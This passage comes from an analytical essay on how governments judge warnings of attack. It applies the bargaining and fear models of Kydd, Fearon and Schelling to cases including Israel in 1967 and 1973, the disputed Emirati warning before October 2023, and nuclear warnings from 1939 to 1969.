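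A mediator that sympathizes too much with the contented state also loses credibility, because its greater dislike of concessions will lead it to hide a real danger. If war would hurt both equally, then with the same values as before, the mediator is credible only if it cares about the disputed prize between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as the contented state does. If the clue is right 80% of the time, the range widens to between about 0.4 and 6. A well-informed mediator can therefore be believed even if its interests only roughly match the contented state's.

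Some evidence supports the model. Kydd cites a study by Patrick Regan in which neutral interventions were associated with longer conflicts than biased ones, and one by Christopher Gelpi in which mediators allied with one side got that side to make concessions. But Kydd admits that many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers, which may have used bribes and pressure to move their allies. He also notes that a good messenger is hard to find. Haig's years of working with the British helped him understand them, but also led the Argentines to think he was on the British side.

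### From news of resolve to news of an attack

A warning of attack, like the mediator's message, gives the recipient no information if the sender would have sent it whatever the evidence showed. A recipient should therefore find out whether the sender has ever told it that a feared attack was not coming, especially when saying so was inconvenient. An ally that would have to help pay for a mobilisation is in much the same position as Kydd's friendly mediator, because it would also like to hear that the danger is small.

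In Kydd's model, a state that believes bad news makes a concession, which makes war less likely. A state that believes an attack is imminent may instead mobilise or strike first. A messenger that only wants peace may therefore be afraid to pass on weak evidence, since a mistaken warning could start a war. If such a messenger does send a warning, the recipient has more reason to believe it than Kydd's model would suggest.

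Kydd also assumes that the mediator loses something if war breaks out, so his model does not cover a sender like Churchill in 1941, whom Stalin suspected of wanting war. Finally, Kydd's mediator reports on the rival's willingness to fight, which the recipient cannot observe directly, but a warning of attack may mention bridges, fuel dumps and troop positions that the recipient can check.

### Israel in 1973

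Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, after the Israeli government had received several warnings. Israel failed to act on them in time largely because its intelligence officers were sure that Egypt would not fight.

Israeli military intelligence relied on a set of assumptions known as "the Concept". By Copple's account, it held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counter-attack on Egyptian territory. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had his staff watch Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign, and he believed that the air force would not be ready before winter. The Egyptians had also concluded that their air force would suffer unacceptable losses, so they planned to begin by sending ground troops across the Suez Canal. The absence of preparations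 at the airfields was therefore weak evidence that no attack was coming.

A belief like the Concept acts as a very low prior probability of attack. In the table above, a government that starts at 0.2% needs two good, independent warnings to pass a 10% threshold. The Concept also gave Israeli analysts an innocent explanation for almost everything they saw. Egypt had held large exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, so troop movements there in October were nearly as likely in a quiet year as before an attack. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it publicly sent 20,000 of them home. Copple describes this as deliberate deception. In Bayesian terms, it worked by raising the rate of false alarms until the real alarm was only weak evidence of an attack.

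In April and May 1973 Israel had received reports of a coming Egyptian attack and raised the readiness of its forces, at considerable expense, although Zeira thought war unlikely. No attack came, and it remains unclear whether Egypt had postponed one or only pretended to prepare it. The outcome strengthened Zeira's reputation, but it should have done so only slightly. A quiet May was likely if the Concept was right, but it was also likely if there was a 10% chance of war, so one quiet month could hardly show which view was correct.

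On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in secret. He told her that Syrian forces had moved into positions from which they could attack, and that he did not expect Syria to act without Egypt. Kydd's reasoning gives some grounds for caution about Hussein, who had lost the West Bank to Israel in 1967 and might have hoped that fear of war would make Israel more willing to negotiate its return. But he took a serious political and personal risk by coming, and the Israelis could check his claim about the Syrian army. They already knew of the Syrian deployment and thought it was a reaction to an air battle on 13 September. They agreed with him that Syria would not fight without Egypt, which reassured them because the Concept ruled out an Egyptian attack.

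The last warning came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the late President Nasser who spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Late on 5 October he met its head, Zvi Zamir, in London and told him that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. Marwan had excellent access to President Sadat but a mixed record, because he had reported earlier war plans that came to nothing. He was right about the day, but the attack began in the early afternoon, not towards sunset as he had said. Zeira later argued that Marwan was a double agent, while the historian Uri Bar-Joseph calls him the spy who saved Israel in the subtitle of a biography.

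Hussein's information came from Syria and Marwan's from Cairo, so neither warning was probably based on the other. In response to Marwan's, Israel began calling up reservists on the morning of 6 October, though it decided not to strike first. But its plans had assumed 48 hours of clear warning before any Egyptian attack, and it had only a few hours left.

### Waiting for a warning that leaves no doubt

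Copple blames that assumption of 48 hours' warning as much as the Concept. American military planners make a similar assumption when they distinguish "ambiguous" from "unambiguous" warning and write plans that begin only after an unambiguous warning. Copple once watched a group of officers spend more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning" for a plan, and they disagreed more strongly at the end than at the start.

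At Pearl Harbor the evidence was plentiful but scattered. On 27 November 1941 the US Navy sent its commanders a war warning, and it also learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were burning their codes. It shared neither fact with the army's intelligence officers in Hawaii, because both services had orders to protect their sources. On the morning of the attack, army radar detected the incoming aircraft about an hour before they arrived, but the duty officer assumed they were American bombers. Copple argues that the commanders had enough evidence to justify precautions but waited for conclusive evidence.

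The action threshold supports this criticism. A government that insists on near certainty has in effect set its threshold close to 100%, which makes sense only if precautions would do almost as much harm as the attack. Copple recommends that planners rely on ambiguous warning instead, and prepare according to the rival's posture and readiness for war.

This advice can lead governments to prepare for attacks that never come, and Copple does not estimate the harm that does. Both of the main cases ended in a surprise attack, but a planner also needs to know how often similar signs led to nothing. Copple writes that there have been dozens of failures for every success like the one in Ukraine, but gives no count. Israel acted on ambiguous evidence in the spring of 1973, and when no attack came, it became slower to act in the autumn. Governments can reduce the harm from false alarms by preparing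 in stages, taking small steps when the probability of attack is low and larger ones only as the evidence improves.

### The disputed warning before October 2023

Israel was surprised again fifty years later, when Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, attacked. More than a year earlier, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack, code-named Jericho Wall. Copple reports that officials in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, dismissed it as "aspirational" because they thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities and would bring too severe a response. In September 2026 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* alleged that the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Mohamed bin Zayed, had personally warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Netanyahu denies it.

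Ynet's *UAE stops short of denying Netanyahu was warned before Oct. 7* summarises the allegation, which comes from the journalists Shlomi Eldar and Ruth Yuval. In early September 2023, talks over Israelis whom Hamas was holding in Gaza had stalled. The Hamas leader there, Yahya Sinwar, told a member of the rival Fatah movement to tell the Israelis that he was planning "a big surprise" if the talks made no progress. The Fatah member told an associate who now advises bin Zayed. The message reached Ronen Bar, head of the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, on 15 September, and he passed it to Netanyahu. About ten days later, on this account, bin Zayed telephoned Netanyahu to make sure he had heard it. Netanyahu allegedly replied that Israel was prepared in Gaza and that trouble was more likely in the West Bank.

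Netanyahu's office said that the UAE had given him no warning. It later said that his telephone records showed no such call, according to *UAE denies claims it warned Netanyahu of Oct. 7 invasion* (Rosenberg, 2026). The Emirati foreign ministry refused to comment on conversations between leaders. *PMO denies Netanyahu received Emirati warning of major Hamas attack* (Levaton) reports that an Emirati source confirmed the story to *The Times of Israel*. Another Emirati official told the state-owned newspaper *The National* that the UAE does not discuss security matters at the level of national leaders. Rosenberg treats the statement to *The National* as a denial, but Eichner and Ben Ari (2026), in *New claims by Emirati official revive questions over warning*, do not think it is one.

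*Haaretz* relied on a Palestinian from Gaza who said he had been present during a conversation involving bin Zayed. *UAE distances itself from report it warned Netanyahu before Oct. 7* (Weiss, 2026) quotes people familiar with Emirati procedure who thought it unlikely that an outsider would have been in the room. *US unaware of early warning prior to October 7 massacre* (Israel National News, 2026) relays a report that the Biden administration knew of no "concrete warning" from the UAE.

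*The New York Times* later reported that the call had taken place. Geo News' *UAE warned Netanyahu of Hamas attack before Oct 7* (2026) summarises the report, which cited people familiar with the call and added that bin Zayed had not said whether to expect rockets or a ground assault. *The New York Times* also reviewed minutes of a meeting between Netanyahu and his security chiefs on 1 October 2023, and five former officials said that he had not raised the warning there. The minutes are good evidence that he did not mention a warning at the meeting, but they cannot show that the call took place. On 29 September 2026 Netanyahu's party, Likud, announced that he had sued several news organisations and journalists. The Times of Israel's *Likud says Netanyahu has sued media outlets over reports* quotes the party as calling the story "a complete lie" published on the eve of an election.

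Almost everyone in this dispute has an interest in the account they give. Netanyahu faces an election in which his responsibility for the attack is a leading issue, and the politicians who have endorsed the story are running against him. Former security officials told Israeli television that they might have reached different conclusions if they had known about the call, but they are also defending their own record.

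Even if the call took place, it may have added less than those officials suggest. According to Eldar, bin Zayed's information and the Shin Bet's tip of 15 September both originated in Sinwar's message to Fatah. If so, the call did not independently confirm the tip and could show only that a well-connected head of state took the message seriously. Sinwar's message was also a threat rather than a warning, and he had good reason to exaggerate because he wanted concessions in the talks. Egypt's intelligence chief allegedly gave a warning in the same period, which Netanyahu also denies. That warning would be stronger evidence if it came from a different source, but its origin is not public.

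Bar has since sued Netanyahu for defamation. Interia's *Ostrzegali przed największym atakiem w historii. "Binjamin Netanjahu nie dał zgody* reports that he has presented documents on more than 20 warnings about Gaza that he says he gave the prime minister in the year before the attack. He accuses Netanyahu of ignoring them to preserve calm. If the documents are accurate, they would be serious evidence against Netanyahu, but their value also depends on how sharply each warning differed from the one before, because a leader who hears every two or three weeks that Gaza is dangerous needs to be told when the danger has changed.

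### A checklist for recipients

People judge a source's knowledge and intentions together. Hu and Ho (2024) model this process in *Common sense reasoning about credibility* and predict that a listener needs some shared knowledge to start from, because a source's statements on familiar topics show how far to trust it on new ones. A recipient should therefore first check whatever parts of the warning it can, and then ask five questions.

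- Motive: what does the sender gain if the recipient believes it, and would it have spoken up if the evidence had pointed the other way?
- Access: how could the sender know this, and does it know the rival's decision or only the rival's preparations?
- Independence: where did each report begin, and would the others still exist if that first source were wrong?
- Record: how often has the sender warned in quiet periods, as well as before real attacks?
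- Cost borne: what has the sender paid or risked to deliver the warning, and how much of the cost of precautions will it share?

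## How to foresee whether a believed warning brings restraint or a first strike

A government that believes a warning must still choose between waiting and striking first. The sender needs to predict that choice before giving the warning, and two models help. Fearon's model shows when the advantage of striking first is so large that no peaceful settlement can last. Schelling's shows how two governments that both prefer peace can attack each other out of fear.

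### When a peaceful settlement can last

Fearon imagines two states, A and B, dividing something worth 1 to each, such as a province. A holds a share *x* and B holds the rest. If they fight, the winner takes the whole province, and both sides bear the costs of war. A first-strike advantage means A is more likely to win if it strikes first than if B does.

Let *F* be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and *S* be A's chance of winning if B strikes first. Let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B. The condition for peace follows in three steps.

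1. By attacking, A can expect *F* − *a*. It will keep the peace only if its share *x* is at least that large.
2. By attacking, B can expect 1 − *S* − *b*. It will keep the peace only if its own share, 1 − *x*, is at least that large, so *x* can be no more than *S* + *b*.
3. A division that satisfies both sides exists only if *F* − *a* is no larger than *S* + *b*, which is the same as *F* − *S* ≤ *a* + *b*.

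In words, peace is possible only if the first-strike advantage is no larger than the two sides' combined costs of war.

Suppose that A would win with probability 0.65 if it struck first and 0.45 if B did, and that fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 0.12 of the province's value. A then needs at least 0.53 of the province. B has a 0.55 chance of winning if it strikes first, so it needs at least 0.43, which leaves A no more than 0.57. Any settlement that gives A between 0.53 and 0.57 will last. If A's chances were 0.70 and 0.40 instead, A would need 0.58 and B would need 0.48. These shares add up to more than the whole province, so no settlement would last.

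If A's chance of winning were 0.55 no matter who attacked first, any share for A between 0.43 and 0.67 would satisfy both sides. The first-strike advantage in the first example removes five-sixths of that range. In the second example, both governments would still prefer a 55–45 split to a war in which they attacked simultaneously. But, like Fearon's gunslingers, neither can credibly promise not to attack first.

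Only an advantage in the odds of winning has this effect. If attackers merely suffer lower costs than defenders, Fearon finds that the range shrinks but the commitment problem does not arise. If new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, governments that care most about survival may become less willing to fight.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often ruled out peace by itself. European leaders in 1914 had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July and began to worry about the advantage only late in the crisis. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other problems worse. When the bargaining range runs only from 0.53 to 0.57, a state that slightly misjudges its opponent's strength can make a demand the opponent will not accept.

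A warning can change how much a side gains by striking first. In the example where no settlement would last, A might respond to a warning by scattering its aircraft, raising its chance of winning after an enemy first strike from 0.40 to 0.48. B would then have less to gain by attacking, and any share for A between 0.58 and 0.60 would keep the peace. News that B had acquired a better weapon for surprise attack would have the opposite effect.

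### When fear is enough

Fearon's condition concerns what each state would gain by attacking a rival that keeps the peace, but a warning makes the recipient doubt that the rival will keep it. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how such doubts can grow. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* retells Schelling's story of a homeowner who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants a gunfight, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

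Suppose two states in this position each get 0 if both stay peaceful. If one strikes while the other stays peaceful, the attacker gets −4, because even a successful war harms the attacker, and the state it strikes gets −10. If both strike at once, each gets −7.

Let *q* be the chance that the other side will attack. Waiting is then worth −10*q* on average. Striking is worth −4 if the other side would have stayed peaceful and −7 if it would have attacked, which averages −4 − 3*q*. Striking is better when *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Both governments like peace best, but either will attack if it believes the chance of the other attacking is above that threshold.

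The recipient can raise this threshold by protecting its forces, because an enemy strike then does less harm. Other countries can raise it by threatening to punish whoever attacks first. The table shows both effects, with the punishment set at 2.

| Recipient's position | Only it strikes | Only the rival strikes | Both strike | It strikes if the chance of attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed forces, no punishment | −4 | −10 | −7 | 57% |
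| Protected forces, no punishment | −4 | −8 | −7 | 80% |
| Exposed forces, punishment | −6 | −10 | −9 | 86% |
| Protected forces, punishment | −6 | −8 | −9 | never |

The punishment also applies when both strike, because a state that attacks an hour before its enemy may not be able to prove that the enemy was coming. In the last row, even a government that is certain of an attack does better by waiting.

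Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, applies similar reasoning to nuclear forces. Each side must be able to shoot back after the other has fired. Two gunfighters in a Western can each kill the other, but the one who is shot first may be unable to return fire. When both sides can retaliate, neither has a strong reason to strike first, or to react quickly to an alarm that may be false.

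Schelling also asked whether a small initial risk of attack could grow as each side worried about the other's fears. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) explains how it could if neither government knows what kind of rival it faces. Suppose 10% of possible governments would attack whatever happened. Another 20% would strike if they saw more than a 5% risk of attack, 30% would do so above 25%, and the remaining 40% above 57%. The initial 10% risk is enough to make the most nervous group strike. That raises the risk to 30%, which makes the next group strike and raises the risk to 60%. The last group then strikes too, so all the governments attack, including the 90% that wanted peace.

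Better protection could stop this spiral. If it raised the last group's threshold to 80%, that group would hold back. If the most nervous group's threshold were 12%, the spiral would never begin.

Fearon is sceptical of such spirals, because two governments that both want peace should be able to tell each other so. He notes that Robert Powell has argued that rational adversaries would not fall into one. The disagreement depends on how sure each side is that the other wants peace. If both are sure, talking should be enough. Baliga and Sjöström assume that a few governments do want war, and that those governments would claim to want peace too. They find that talk can help, but that in general only a binding treaty removes the danger.

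Intelligence and alert systems can add to the fear. In Schelling's model, each side decides how sensitive to make its warning system. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms, which can set off an attack by mistake. If one side makes its system more sensitive, the other faces a greater risk of a mistaken attack and will usually do the same. Both would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive, but such an agreement is hard to check because much depends on how long commanders would wait to be sure, which an inspector cannot see. Schelling suggests that the richer side might even pay to improve its rival's warning system.

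An ally that passes on every alarm has much the same effect as an oversensitive radar if the recipient's forces are ready to attack at short notice. Passing on every alarm matters less if the recipient responds first by taking shelter.

### The two effects of a warning

A warning removes the attacker's surprise but also raises the recipient's fear, and the table helps to show which effect will be stronger.

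Suppose a government with exposed forces thinks there is a 30% chance of attack, and a warning raises its estimate to 70%. If it has no time to protect its forces, it will strike, because the risk now exceeds its 57% threshold for striking first. If it has time to move its aircraft into shelters, the threshold rises to 80% and it will wait. The same warning, believed to the same degree, can therefore lead to either result. A sender worried about provoking a first strike has good reason to warn early, while the recipient still has alternatives to striking.

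The expected attacker will react as well. One that was counting on surprise may give up when it sees the target preparing. But if it was mobilising out of fear, the target's preparations may look like the attack it feared. Shelters and dispersed aircraft are less alarming than bombers on alert because they are of little use in an attack. Schelling favoured forces that could survive a surprise attack but could not carry one out.

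In some disputes, fear encourages restraint. Suppose that two states want an empty island. Seizing it is worth 2, losing it to the other side is worth −3, and a clash between two landing forces is worth −7 to each. Each government will land troops only if it thinks the chance that the other will land is below one in three. If a warning convinces it that the other side's troops are on their way, it will keep its own troops at home. Game theorists call this situation chicken.

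The sender of a warning needs to know whether the recipient would rather fight or give way once the rival moves. If the recipient would rather fight, a warning may encourage it to move first. If it would rather give way, a warning should restrain it, although the rival may then get what it wants without a fight.

A third party can exploit these reactions to fear. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjostrom, 2012) models a conflict in which an outsider can make a public statement. Where fear leads to attack, a hawkish outsider can make both sides more aggressive by sending an alarming message. In a game of chicken, a dovish outsider can send a message that makes one side back down but the other bolder.

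### How often governments strike first

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive attacks among the wars fought since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. But *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley, 2006) estimates that 29% of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive.

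Lindley combined databases that record which state attacked first and which states wanted to change the existing order. In 15 wars, a state content with that order attacked one that wanted to change it. He counts these as pre-emptive or preventive, assuming that a contented state attacks only because it feels forced to. In 53 wars, a state that wanted change attacked a contented one, and he counts these as aggression. Another 11 cases were unclear, with both sides wanting change in nine and neither side wanting it in two.

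He divided up the unclear cases by comparing the attackers' strength. The attacker had on average 45% of the two sides' combined power in the 15 wars he counts as pre-emptive or preventive, and 70% in the 53 wars of aggression. The attackers in the unclear cases were mostly weak, and their average strength suggested that about eight of the 11 wars were pre-emptive or preventive. That makes 23 wars out of 79, or 29%. Counting none of the unclear cases gives 19%, and counting all of them gives 33%.

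Much of the disagreement between Reiter and Lindley comes from definitions. Lindley's databases do not record how close the feared attack was, so he could not separate pre-emption from prevention. He also had to infer motives from how other scholars had classified each state. His rules class the American war in Vietnam as pre-emptive or preventive, though he admits many analysts would hesitate to do so. He kept such odd classifications to avoid being accused of adjusting the data to suit his argument.

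Only one of Reiter's three cases, the 1967 war, clearly counts under Lindley's rules. Lindley classifies the First World War as Austro-Hungarian aggression. He treats the Korean War as a single war that North Korea started, and places it among the unclear cases. Reiter's count is the better guide for a warning of imminent attack because it covers only pre-emption.

Neither count gives the chance that a government will strike once it believes a warning. Both scholars began with lists of wars, which leave out every crisis in which a frightened government held back and no war followed. To estimate that chance, a sender would need to know how often governments have expected an imminent attack, which neither study reports. Three pre-emptive wars would mean a rate of 10% if there had been 30 such occasions and 1% if there had been 300.

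Data on wars can miss restraint even when a war follows. Lindley's data list the 1973 war as an Egyptian and Syrian attack and don't show that Israel decided not to strike first. Such data can also miss decisions not to start a preventive war. The United States never used its early monopoly on atomic weapons to attack the Soviet Union, and the Office of Net Assessment thinks the main reason was probably a moral aversion to starting wars.

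Pre-emption may also be rare because the conditions that favor it are rare. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that the advantage of striking first seldom outweighs the losses from war. Governments help keep that advantage small by hiding submarines and building shelters, so the record may be a poor guide to what would happen if they stopped. A sender should begin with a low estimate of the risk of a first strike, and raise it if the recipient's forces are exposed, if the recipient has little time, and if the recipient expects no serious punishment. Much of this was true of Israel by June 1967.

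### The false warning of May 1967

On 13 May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops near the Syrian border and planned to attack Syria. They told Anwar Sadat, then speaker of the Egyptian parliament, as he passed through Moscow, and Soviet officials in Cairo gave a similar report. The warning was false. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders knew this, and whether they wanted a crisis or hoped Egypt would frighten Israel into leaving Syria alone.

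The story was easy to believe. In January U Thant, the United Nations secretary-general, had appealed to Israel and Syria over reports of a threatening build-up on both sides of their border. In April Israeli pilots had shot down six Syrian aircraft in one day. In May the press attributed statements to senior Israelis that U Thant considered so threatening as to be inflammatory. Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria the previous November. President Nasser's Arab rivals were also mocking him for sheltering behind the UN troops who had stood between Egypt and Israel since the Suez war.

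Egypt put its forces on alert on 14 May and began moving troops into the Sinai desert, towards Israel. Its chief of staff, General Mohammed Fawzi, flew to Damascus the same day to check the report. He found no evidence of an Israeli build-up and said so when he returned. Levi Eshkol, the Israeli prime minister, invited the Soviet ambassador to inspect the border himself, but the ambassador declined.

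In the State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Posts* of 15 May, American officials called the latest reports from Israel reassuring but said they did not yet know what Egypt was up to. Washington urged restraint on Israel, Syria and Egypt. Israel then assured U Thant that it had no unusual concentrations of troops on the Syrian border and would not start any fighting. On 19 May, U Thant told the United Nations Security Council that UN observers had found no build-up on either side.

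By then Egypt had gone further. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the crisis, an Egyptian officer delivered a letter from Fawzi to the UN commander in Gaza on the evening of 16 May. Fawzi asked the commander to remove his troops from the observation posts along the Egyptian border, explaining that Egyptian forces had gathered there to be ready to act if Israel attacked any Arab country. Two days later Egypt asked the whole UN force to leave, and U Thant agreed.

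On the night of 22 May Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, which used them to reach Israel's southern port of Eilat. Israel had said for ten years that it would regard this as an act of war. *Thant Cuts Short Cairo Mission*, a newspaper report of 26 May, describes Arab troops moving towards Israel's borders, a mock air raid in Cairo, and orders to bakers to stock three months' supply of flour. On 30 May King Hussein of Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

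The checks failed partly because they came after Nasser had publicly moved his army. He had gained a good deal of prestige by sending the UN away, and he would have lost prestige by bringing his troops home. An empty border also didn't rule out a planned Israeli attack, because Israel relied on reservists it could call up in about two days. Nasser may have stopped caring whether the warning was true once it had given him a reason to act.

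Israel now faced a real Egyptian army on its southern border. It called up its reservists, which took so many men out of work that the economy could not bear a long wait. Its air force had a plan to destroy Egypt's aircraft on the ground, but the plan depended on surprise. Israel therefore had a large first-strike advantage, which it might lose at any moment if Egypt attacked first or scattered its aircraft.

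For about two weeks, fear of losing American support held Israel back. In The JC's *America was adamant Israel was not to pre-empt*, the Israeli intelligence chief Meir Amit recalls that the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv, John Hadden, told him on 25 May not to strike first. Hadden threatened that American forces would land on Egypt's side if Israel attacked. American planners had revived a contingency plan of this kind, but nobody had assigned troops to it. The next day, President Johnson gave the Israeli foreign minister a milder warning that Israel would be alone only if it decided to go alone.

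Meanwhile, Israel told Washington that Egypt was about to attack. American intelligence officers doubted this, but Johnson's officials urged the Egyptian ambassador to show restraint, and in the early hours of 27 May the Soviet ambassador woke Nasser to urge him to do the same. Egypt did not attack. Some historians believe that these messages stopped an air raid planned for that morning, while others doubt that Nasser had ever approved one.

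Nasser said in a speech that July that he had told his commanders on 2 June that Israel would probably strike on 5 June, beginning with the air force. He preferred to take the first blow because he feared the diplomatic consequences of attacking first and did not expect the damage to be decisive. Amit, meanwhile, had returned from Washington with the impression that the Americans would no longer object to an Israeli attack. The Israeli cabinet voted for war on 4 June.

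On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force within a few hours. Nasser had predicted the date correctly, but his aircraft were still parked in the open. Israel won the war in six days and captured Sinai, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

The case fits Schelling's account of fear well. A false report of Israeli preparations led Egypt to mobilise, which frightened Israel, and Israel attacked once the risk of punishment seemed to have fallen. Whether Egypt was about to attack is less certain, even though RAND uses the war as its model of pre-emption. Menachem Begin, who had joined the Israeli cabinet during the crisis, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove that Nasser was really about to attack. Israel may also have fought to reopen the straits and to restore its power to deter its neighbours. If so, the danger of an imminent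 attack was only one of its motives, and the war is a mixed example of pre-emption.

### Why Israel waited in October 1973

Early on 6 October 1973 most Israeli leaders finally accepted that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. That morning the chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to bomb Syria before the attack began and to mobilise on a large scale. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, opposed the air strike. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large call-up of reservists but decided not to strike first.

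She was thinking mainly of the United States. In her memoirs she recalls telling her colleagues that Israel might need help, and would get none if it struck first. Her government also told Washington that it did not intend to attack, and asked the Americans to pass this on to Cairo and Damascus. Israel's own intelligence officers had said so often that war was unlikely that Israel would have found it hard to convince anyone it had acted in self-defence.

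The military position had also changed since 1967. Israeli troops now stood on the Suez Canal, with the Sinai desert between the Egyptian army and Israel's cities. Dayan and others believed that the forces on both fronts could hold until the reserves arrived, so an enemy first strike seemed much less dangerous than it had in 1967. Egypt had built concrete shelters for its aircraft and a thick belt of anti-aircraft missiles, so Israel had less to gain by striking first. Elazar was proposing to bomb only Syria, and he could not promise a victory like that of 5 June 1967.

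Israel was therefore close to the last row of the table. It expected to survive the first blow and to lose its most important friend if it struck first, so it held back even though it was nearly certain of the attack. In 1967 its leaders had been less sure of an attack, but they thought that waiting was more dangerous and, by the end, that Washington would forgive a first strike.

Meir's decision not to strike first had serious consequences for Israel. Egyptian troops crossed the canal in strength that afternoon, and Syrian tanks broke through on the southern Golan Heights. About a week later the United States began a large airlift of arms to Israel. Meir's defenders see the airlift as proof that she was right, but nobody knows what Washington would have done if Israel had struck first. The air strike might also have achieved little, because Syria too had strong missile defences. Believing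 the warning two days earlier would probably have helped Israel more than the air strike, since it could have had its reserves at the front before the attack without striking first.

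## Warnings that a rival is close to a decisive weapon: the nuclear record

In October 1973 Israel learned within hours that its last warning of attack was true. A warning that a rival is close to a decisive weapon can take years to prove right or wrong. In that time the recipient can build its own weapon, negotiate or attack, and governments have done all three since 1939.

### The 1939 letter to Roosevelt

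Einstein's letter to Roosevelt of 2 August 1939 grew out of the fears of Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933. It combined a piece of intelligence with the scientific claim that a chain reaction in uranium would soon be possible and might lead to a bomb. In the text reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Einstein calls the bomb "much less certain" than the chain reaction, and imagines one that arrives by boat and destroys a port.

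The intelligence about Germany came in the last paragraph of the letter, where Einstein (1939) wrote that he understood Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He thought this might be because the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. He did not say how far the Germans had got, and he had no way of knowing.

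According to the Library of Congress (2020), the letter did not reach Roosevelt until October. He appointed a committee, which at first had $6,000 to spend on experiments. The letter helped to start the race, but the large American effort began only two years later, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was practicable.

Germany began a uranium programme in September 1939, but in 1942 its army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers that showed how little Germany had done. By then the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, employed more than 100,000 people. It cost about $2 billion and produced its first explosion in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual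 Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger."

Roosevelt's first response was still reasonable, because a German bomb would have been a catastrophe and a few thousand dollars of research was a small precaution. The Americans did worse later. They tested the scientific claim in their own laboratories, but until late 1943 they made little organised effort to find out how far Germany's bomb work had progressed.

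In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and argued that they must be working on it in secret. Soviet spies reported the same thing, and Stalin started his own programme.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. A committee of experts warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy, then a senator, accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap" to open.

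The estimate described what Soviet industry could build if it tried, but many people took it as a forecast of what it would build. American U-2 spy planes had found no missile bases beyond the test sites, but they had photographed only part of the country, so people who believed in the missile gap could argue that the missiles were elsewhere. The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new American land-based missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap but would not reveal the U-2 flights to make his case.

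In September 1961, satellite photographs led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably below ten. Khrushchev had decided not to build his cumbersome first missile in quantity. The United States was already ahead, and by 1967 it had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines.

The American programmes continued after the correction. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but Kennedy asked Congress the next month for more missile submarines and more capacity to build land-based missiles. He also wanted them because missiles in silos and submarines were harder to destroy than bombers. The Soviet Union now faced a real gap, and many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to close it.

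### The Soviet soundings of 1969

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, a year after Kennedy's envoy had failed to interest Khrushchev in joint action to prevent it. By 1969 Soviet officials were themselves asking about an attack on China. The CIA thought China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, which a capable enemy could destroy in a first strike.

Fighting broke out on 2 March, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. Gerson (2010) concludes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao Zedong wanted to deter Soviet aggression, but that Moscow took the ambush as proof of China's hostility. Soviet radio stations broadcast threats in Mandarin that cited the power of Soviet nuclear rockets, while Soviet diplomats proposed talks. Beijing dismissed the threats and put off the talks.

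That summer Soviet officials began asking foreigners, including the Communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy, how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department the same question over lunch. Stearman replied that he could not predict exactly what the United States would do, but that it would view a major conflict "with considerable concern" and would want to stay out. A Soviet planner could have taken this to mean that Washington would not punish an attack.

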